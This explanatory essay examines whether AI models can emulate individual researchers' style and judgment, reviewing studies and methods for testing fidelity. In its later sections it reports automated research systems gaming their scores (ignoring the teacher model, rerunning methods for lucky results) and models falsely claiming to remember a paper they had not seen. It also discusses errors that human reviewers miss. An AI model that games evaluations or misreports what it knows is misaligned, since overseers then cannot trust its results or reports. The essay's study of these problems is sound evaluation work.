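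Chakrabarty and colleagues first gave the models only a prompt, with 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. The trained writers strongly preferred the human imitations, both for style and for quality. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, and the preference reversed. By their estimates, trained writers now had a 74% chance of choosing the AI passage as closer to the author's style and a 58% chance of choosing it as better written. For general readers the figures were 80% and 70%. An AI-text detector caught 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The median cost was $81 per author, and models trained on more text did no better.

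*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers after the AI was fine-tuned. When these readers, who were writers themselves, learned that they had preferred AI writing, many of them began to see the value of writing in the process and intention behind it rather than in the text.

The study compared the models with human imitators, so it doesn't show that the models wrote as well as the authors themselves. The models also didn't have to decide what to write about. Each prompt described in detail what happened in one of the author's own passages, which Chakrabarty and colleagues had kept out of the training data. The equivalent test for an emulated researcher would supply the problem, the method and the result, and ask for a write-up. The study is good evidence that fine-tuning can produce a convincing style match for the price of a few books, but it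 didn't test whether a model can choose a good problem.

Prompting alone is a less reliable way to copy an ordinary person's style. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, had six models imitate 100 Amazon reviewers from short samples. They used software to measure whether each imitation was close enough to the sample to pass as the same person's work. Most of the models struggled. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it reused sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors repeat themselves. A model that recycles a researcher's favourite sentences could fool someone who knows their papers well, as the borrowed motif in Beltracchi's *Red Picture with Horses* fooled the auction house.

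### When style and substance come apart

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models*, gave seven models the opening chapters of five novels and had them continue the story. The novels came out after the models, so the models could not have memorised them. Another language model and five literature students rated the continuations closer to the novelists' linguistic style than to their narrative structure. Deciding what happens next in a novel is at least a little like deciding what to try next in research. Five novels is a small sample, though, and a good continuation doesn't have to follow the author's plot.

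In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one author from ten years of private messages, and tested it on the author's friends and colleagues. In each round, one of them chatted with two unnamed participants and tried to pick out the author. They picked the author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the choice was between the system and a human friend impersonating the author, they picked the system in 7 of 10. With so few rounds, neither result can be distinguished from chance. The chats lasted at most ten minutes and concerned topics such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so they offered little opportunity to test anyone's judgment.

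In the Individual Turing Test, a related study that Wellyanto and colleagues summarise, a person's acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely each was to come from that person. Current methods failed to convince acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Fine-tuning captured everyday chat style better, while methods that looked up the person's old messages did better on opinions and preferences. The best method for imitating someone's style may therefore not be the best for reproducing their opinions.

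A further experiment in 2026 separated a model's writing style from the identity it claims. The experimenters had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer ordinary requests while imitating one another. They removed explicit references to identity from the answers, then fine-tuned three other models on them in 36 training runs. According to a classifier that recognises each model family's writing, the trained models moved about 10.6 percentage points towards the imitated family. But when the experimenters asked the trained models what they were, claims to belong to the imitated family rose by only 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The trained models still tended to claim the identity of the model that had actually written the answers.

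Training clearly transferred a style here and left another trait almost unchanged, although one of the three trained models, DeepSeek, sometimes did take on the imitated identity. This is only indirect evidence about emulated researchers, because the models were imitating other AI models, not people. A model's claim to be Claude is also a poor guide to its judgment, since it could make the claim and still choose quite different research problems from Claude.

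### A test on 217 researchers

*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) directly tested how models imitate researchers. Gu, Liu and colleagues collected 3,422 first-author papers by 217 prominent AI researchers and extracted the background, motivation, approach and solution from each paper's introduction. They then grouped each researcher's papers by topic and set aside those on the most recent topic as held-out work, meaning work by the imitated person that the developer keeps back to test the model. The main experiments used the 100 researchers whose papers PhD students had annotated by hand.

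A model received the problem from a held-out paper on a different topic and had to write an approach and a solution as the researcher would. Because the topic was different, the model couldn't do well just by repeating the researcher's old methods. It had to carry over something more general, such as a habit of blaming the data before the algorithm.

Gu and colleagues varied what else the model saw:

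- no papers by anyone
- papers by other researchers, chosen at random
- the right researcher's papers on earlier topics
- the right researcher's other papers on the same recent topic
- the real paper's own motivation, which gives away its core idea

Another model, GPT-5-nano, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it fitted the researcher's assumptions, strategy, logic and vocabulary, and on whether it avoided methods the researcher had criticised.

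Averaged over those five scores, GPT-5.1 got 4.22 with the right researcher's earlier papers, 4.18 with no papers, and 4.10 with other researchers' papers. The other three models in the main comparison also did better with the right researcher's papers than with other researchers', so whose papers a model is given does affect what it writes. On a separate score for similarity to the researcher's actual solution, all four models did slightly worse with the researcher's earlier papers than with none. The wrong researcher's papers seem to have hurt the models' performance, and the right researcher's papers added very little to what the models would have written without them.

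A high score also means little here, because a model with no information about the researcher averaged 4.18 out of 5. Most of that score must come from things that any sensible answer to the same problem would include. The average rose to 4.40 when the model had papers on the same recent topic, but those papers could help it with the subject as well as with the person.

Three senior PhD students also rated the answers, with one held-out paper for each of 100 researchers. The table gives their ratings as percentages.

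| Model and papers supplied | No relation to the researcher's thinking | Simple imitation of earlier work | Attempted but failed transfer of thinking | Successful transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, earlier topics | 11 | 58 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B, same recent topic | 3 | 35 | 60 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1, earlier topics | 9 | 51 | 38 | 2 |
| GPT-5.1, same recent topic | 3 | 26 | 67 | 4 |

The raters therefore judged that the models had successfully transferred the researcher's thinking in 0–2% of cases when they had papers on earlier topics, and in 1–4% when they had papers on the recent one. With the earlier papers, the most common result was simple imitation. Gu and colleagues call the models "lazy" because they often reused techniques or experimental set-ups from the papers instead of working out how the researcher approaches problems. Van Meegeren took a similar shortcut when he painted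 the same white jug into one "Vermeer" after another.

Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training a separate version for each researcher hardly changed the reasoning scores. Training one version on all the researchers, with a written profile to identify each, brought the wording closer to the real text but made the reasoning worse. For Qwen3, a measure of word overlap rose from 23.1 to 27.2, while the score for matching the researcher's logic fell from 3.44 to 2.59. Llama's scores mostly followed the same pattern, though it got better at avoiding methods the researcher had criticised. Anyone who judged these models by their wording would therefore have preferred the ones that reasoned less like the researcher. Gu and colleagues suggest that training on many people at once averages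 out what is distinctive about each.

One method did raise the reasoning scores substantially. It drafted an answer, looked up the researcher's earlier work, and then rewrote the answer to fit a profile of their assumptions, strategy, logic, vocabulary and dislikes. Qwen3's score for logic rose to 3.97. GPT-5-nano scored the answers on the same five things that made up the profile, so the test was no longer an independent check, and neither was Lombardo's look at the notepaper. But the answers also became somewhat more similar to the researchers' real solutions, which suggests that at least part of the improvement was genuine.

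The results have limits. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much stronger. An AI judge produced most of the scores, and the human raters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.43 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). With 100 papers per row, the difference between 2% and 4% is two papers. The reported ratings also cover only the models' answers, and the raters might have failed to recognise the thinking in some of the researchers' real solutions too.

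The experiment also tested weaker imitations than the proposal calls for. Models that worked from a researcher's papers were given only two at a time, and the fine-tuned models were far smaller than the best available. A developer who fine-tuned a leading model on everything Yudkowsky has written might get a better result. And an introduction is a polished account of a project, often influenced by co-authors and reviewers, so even a perfect imitation of one might miss how the researcher made the choices.

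### The part that belongs to one person

The high scores for models with no papers point to a general difficulty. Researchers in the same field agree on so much that a model can often match one of them by giving the answer most of them would give. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a research community's papers up to a certain date and compared the models' forecasts with what the community studied next. A model good at this would sometimes predict an individual's next project correctly simply because that person was turning to the same topics as everyone else.

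Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured this effect in models that predict how particular people answer survey questions. Suppose most people give a product 7 out of 10 and one person gives it 4. A model that predicts 7 for everybody will look fairly accurate overall, but it has learned nothing about that person. Ahn and colleagues therefore separated the average answer to each question from how each person's answer differed from it. In all four datasets, predicting the average for everyone was more accurate than the language model's personalised predictions.

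In one dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their departures from the average was stable. Most of the stable part concerned particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. A person's own earlier answers recovered 58% of this question-specific part, while the language model recovered about 10%.

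Fine-tuning made the answers look more human but predict individuals less well. In another dataset, it raised the spread of GPT-4.1's answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the share of variation the model explained through question-specific differences fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7. Joint training similarly brought Gu and colleagues' models closer to the researchers' wording but further from their reasoning.

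Survey answers differ greatly from research decisions, and a survey profile contains much less than a career's worth of papers. The results also varied with how closely the profile related to the question. The model recovered roughly a quarter of the stable question-specific differences on questions about which policies people supported, but less than a hundredth on the other questions. A researcher's papers bear directly on research, so an emulated researcher might do better than the overall figure of a tenth. But any competent model can supply the judgment that a researcher shares with colleagues, so the reason to emulate Yudkowsky in particular is to capture where his judgment differs from theirs.

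## Testing an emulated researcher without relying on style

A test of an emulated researcher has to compare it with the researcher and with a generic model, meaning an equally capable model not trained or prompted to imitate the researcher.

### Predicting later choices

One check is to pick a date, give the model only what the researcher wrote before it, and ask which problem the researcher took up next and how they approached it. Splitting by date alone makes the test too easy if the researcher has stayed on one topic. When Gu and colleagues held back the topic as well, a model given the researcher's own papers did hardly better than the generic model.

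Vague predictions can spoil this check. In the community forecasts that Li and colleagues tested, a model got five attempts and succeeded if at least one matched a paper from the next few months. Working from a summary of recent papers, the small model Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 95% of the time, against 76% for GPT-4.1. But the Qwen2.5 models' forecasts were also broader, which makes a match easier, and Li and colleagues could not tell how much of the advantage came from this. One forecasting system's score also varied substantially with the AI model that judged the matches. A tester should therefore decide in advance how specific a prediction has to be.

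In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used code repositories, which keep a dated record of every saved change, to recover some of the choices that papers leave out. They grouped the changes with a language model and extracted 13,271 decisions about methods and experiments from 599 projects. The projects' researchers later abandoned or replaced about 24% of these decisions. These reversals are useful for a test because knowing when to drop an approach is part of research judgment. However, only about 4% of the papers that Gong and colleagues started with had a usable history, and a shared repository records the choices of a team rather than one person.

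### Asking the researcher first

If the researcher is alive and willing, the tester can ask them the same questions as the model. The researcher should write down a decision before seeing the model's answer, since a fluent answer might persuade them that they would have said the same. A reader of the early proposal to fine-tune a model on MIRI's writings suggested comparing the two sets of answers and also having the researcher rate the model as a substitute. The rating is weaker evidence than the comparison because it again depends on how the answers read.

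A researcher's quick answer may be a poor standard, though. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals written by a model, spending about six minutes on each. They agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and sometimes found that one of them had misread the text. After the discussion, a researcher's high-confidence preferences matched those of researchers outside the pair 68% of the time.

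Low agreement between researchers could mean that each has a distinctive judgment worth copying, or that each was partly guessing. To find out which, the tester has to ask each researcher the same questions again, after enough time for them to forget their first answers.

### How many decisions are enough?

Suppose a tester has 100 held-out decisions, each a choice between two options. The emulated researcher agrees with the real one on 70, and a generic model agrees on 66. On a retest, the real researcher makes the same choice as before on 85.

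A generic model that imitates no one reaches 66% agreement, so the emulated researcher's 70% is weak evidence of a good likeness. The retest is 19 points above the generic model, and the emulated researcher closes 4 of those points, or about a fifth of the gap.

Even those 4 points may be luck. The standard error, a measure of how much a score would vary from one sample of decisions to another, is:

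√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points

The gain is smaller than that, and comparing the two models decision by decision helps only a little. If they differ on 20 decisions, and the emulated researcher is right on 12 and the generic model on 8, the standard error of the gain is about 4.5 points. Even in the most favourable case, where they differ on only 4 decisions and the emulated researcher is right on all of them, the result would happen by chance one time in 16.

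If the models keep differing on 20 of every 100 decisions, the tester needs about 500 decisions for a 4-point gain to be twice its standard error. The median project in Gong and colleagues' data yielded 15 decisions, so reaching 500 would take more than 30 such projects by the same person.

Baig and colleagues' real results have the same difficulty. They built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher had a clear and confident preference. They estimate that other researchers would share that preference 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, give or take roughly 10 points, which is only slightly better than guessing. The comparison with humans is also uneven, because the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not. And by choosing pairs on which researchers tend to agree, Baig and colleagues probably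 removed many cases where one person's judgment differs from everyone else's. A test of fidelity needs those cases, though leaving them out is sensible for measuring good judgment in general.

### Comparing decisions without the prose

Judges who compare the researcher's answer with the model's should see only the decisions in each, so that they cannot reward a favourite turn of phrase. A tester can reduce both answers to the same short form, listing the problem, the approach, the first experiment and the result that would make the researcher give up. The records that Gong and colleagues extracted are similar, since each describes one change to a method or experiment and notes whether it lasted.

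But a decision can be a mannerism too. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' past preferences, the models often fell back on simple rules, such as which techniques a researcher liked. Such rules often work, because someone who has used a technique in ten papers will probably use it in the eleventh. They fail when the researcher sees that the technique doesn't suit the problem, so the test needs to include some decisions where the researcher departed from habit.

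Rewriting answers to remove their style can introduce errors. An editor might turn a vague suggestion into a definite plan. The editor also should not know which answer came from the model. AI judges are sensitive to the order in which answers appear, so they should see each pair in both orders. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of two proposals, some models' stated probabilities moved by as much as 25 percentage points.

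### Proposing the next safety experiment

A 2026 experiment compared decisions in this way for AI safety research. The experimenter took four recent papers, hid everything except the main finding, and asked seven models to propose the missing follow-up experiments. Each model could submit up to 64 proposals. Another model then checked whether any proposal varied the same thing as a hidden experiment, regardless of the result the proposal predicted.

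Results varied more between papers than between models. With 64 proposals each, the models together found all 8 hidden experiments in one paper, 10 of 12 in another and 7 of 9 in a third, but only 2 of 7 in the fourth. That paper was about models that misbehave only when a prompt resembles their harmful training data. The five experiments that every model missed applied the finding to inoculation prompting, a technique that asks a model to misbehave during training so that it will behave well afterwards. Even when the experimenter revealed one of the five, no model proposed the two least obvious of the other four.

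The experiment is too weak to show that the models lacked the researchers' insight. It covered four papers, with four runs for each setting, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was also one of the models being tested. One reader, who was building a similar test, objected that the proposals are hard to grade because many papers could reasonably have gone in several directions. Some of the unmatched proposals were sensible. For example, the original paper had mixed poisonous fish recipes with harmless ones, and GPT-5.5 suggested making the fish recipes harmless and the others poisonous, to see whether the effect depended on fish.

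A tester who runs the experiments a model proposes can avoid penalising good ideas that nobody had published. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six frontier models seven new papers on language processing and had each model propose small experiments and rank them before anyone knew the results. A separate AI system then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last. AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper.

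The rankings were less impressive. In 38% of cases, a model's first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the model had written first did about as well, with a difference of 3 points and a confidence interval from −8 to 15. So Kanke found many worthwhile experiments but little evidence that the models could choose which to run, and choosing is the part of research judgment that an emulated researcher is supposed to supply. The study had no human baseline and all its ratings came from AI models, so human researchers might not have ranked the experiments any better.

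Running the experiments also matters because proposals can seem better than they are. Kanke cites earlier work in which expert reviewers rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from human researchers. The models' advantage disappeared after researchers carried out the ideas.

### Searching for leaked answers

A model may also succeed because its training data included the answers. The developer can search the fine-tuning texts for the held-out papers and for talks, drafts and posts that describe them, though a search for exact wording will miss paraphrases. The developer usually can't search a commercial model's original training data. Li and colleagues warn that this data may include the newer papers even if the model is later given only older ones.

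Asking a model whether it has already seen a paper is unreliable. In the experiment with hidden follow-ups, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that they recognised one of the papers and recalled its missing experiments. A reader pointed out that Haiku came out in October 2025 and the paper in December, so Haiku could not have remembered it. The experimenter then asked models to name a paper's authors from its title alone. Three models got four of the five surnames right for a different paper, but many of its authors had also written a well-known earlier paper on a related subject, so the models could have been guessing. The reader suggested asking for as many details of a paper as possible and comparing the answers with those of a model too old to have seen it.

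It is safer to use decisions people made after the model's training data ends. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) recommends finished research projects of this kind as difficult problems with known solutions. But few researchers make 500 recorded decisions in the months after that cutoff, and the tester has to start again with each new model.

### Scoring the work by its results

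Another check is to measure whether the model's work succeeds, without comparing it to the researcher's. Anthropic tested its automated alignment researchers, the nine copies of Claude, this way in April 2026. They had to find better ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising an AI more capable than themselves. Their score didn't depend on how well they wrote up their methods. It was 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher and 1 if it did as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

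A high score can still overstate a method's value. The best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and coding (0.47), but the second-best made the coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The copies also tried to game the score. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries. It says it chose this research problem because it had a single objective measure, which most alignment problems lack.

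In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared their later systems with 28 experienced safety researchers, who contributed 30 ideas for fixing seven kinds of alignment failure. The systems beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the systems, because they tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result.

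In a second comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the systems choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. One idea captures only a small part of a person's judgment, but the result suggests that human guidance adds little when there is a good way to score the work. The case for emulating a particular researcher therefore depends mostly on problems that can't be scored well.

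Those are also the problems on which human approval is least reliable. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute about tasks that lack clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about whether a new AI is safe. If people train a model by rewarding the answers they approve of, it learns to avoid the mistakes they notice, and the mistakes that remain are mostly ones they miss. Some may be unlike any human mistake, so reviewers won't think to look for them.

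Bowkis and colleagues add that the errors may be correlated. Ten papers that each suggest an AI is safe are weaker evidence than they seem if they all assume the same theory of how models behave, because they could all be wrong together. In most sciences later work would expose the error, but here people might discover it only after deploying a dangerous system.

The argument doesn't assume that the AI is trying to deceive anyone. It is a prediction rather than a measured result, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that human research also contains undetected errors and that many of current models' errors are easy to catch. The least certain step is the claim that AI errors will become harder to spot than human ones. But the argument is already a good reason not to accept an emulated researcher's work just because experts find it convincing.

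### When a check becomes a target

A check is no longer independent once a developer trains the model to pass it. Van Meegeren prepared his paint to pass the alcohol test, so passing was weak evidence of the paint's age. Similarly, if a developer trains an emulated researcher to agree with 100 of the real researcher's decisions, its agreement on those 100 is no longer evidence of how it would decide other questions.

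Choosing between versions can have the same effect without any further training. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions that are no better than the generic model in the invented example, and keeps the one with the highest score. That version could easily lead by 4 points through luck. Chen and colleagues confirmed that their systems had cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, the system had exploited luck in a similar way, by rerunning the same method to try for a better score.

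Chen and colleagues found that improving a model on a single benchmark did not produce gains that carried over to other tests, so they scored each method on three to five benchmarks and hid another from the systems. They recognised that once they had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further, it could no longer serve as the final test of that choice. For that test they used Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents new situations for another. The equivalent for an emulated researcher is a set of decisions that the developer sets aside until the model is finished and then uses once.

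### Problems the researcher never worked on

None of these checks can establish fidelity on a problem the researcher never worked on if nobody can ask them about it. The researcher may have died, or thousands of copies may be producing questions faster than one person could answer them. Testers can sometimes still check whether the work is correct, for example by having a computer verify a theorem the emulation has proved. But that doesn't show that the researcher would have tried that route or thought the theorem worth proving, because there is no decision of theirs to compare with.

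A model that had matched a researcher on hundreds of decisions across several topics, including decisions that broke with the researcher's habits, would be more likely to match them on the next one. This inference weakens as the new problem becomes less like the tested ones. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty for automated alignment research in general, because nobody can directly measure whether a skill carries over to a task that nobody can evaluate. Supporters of emulated researchers most want help with the problems that much more capable AI will create, and these may be very different from anything in a current researcher's papers.

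Even a living researcher can only partly fill this gap. Their answer after ten minutes may differ from the one they would reach after a year, and the point of the emulation was to save them that year. There may not be a definite answer to match, because their conclusion after a year on an unfamiliar problem might depend on which experiment they happened to try first.
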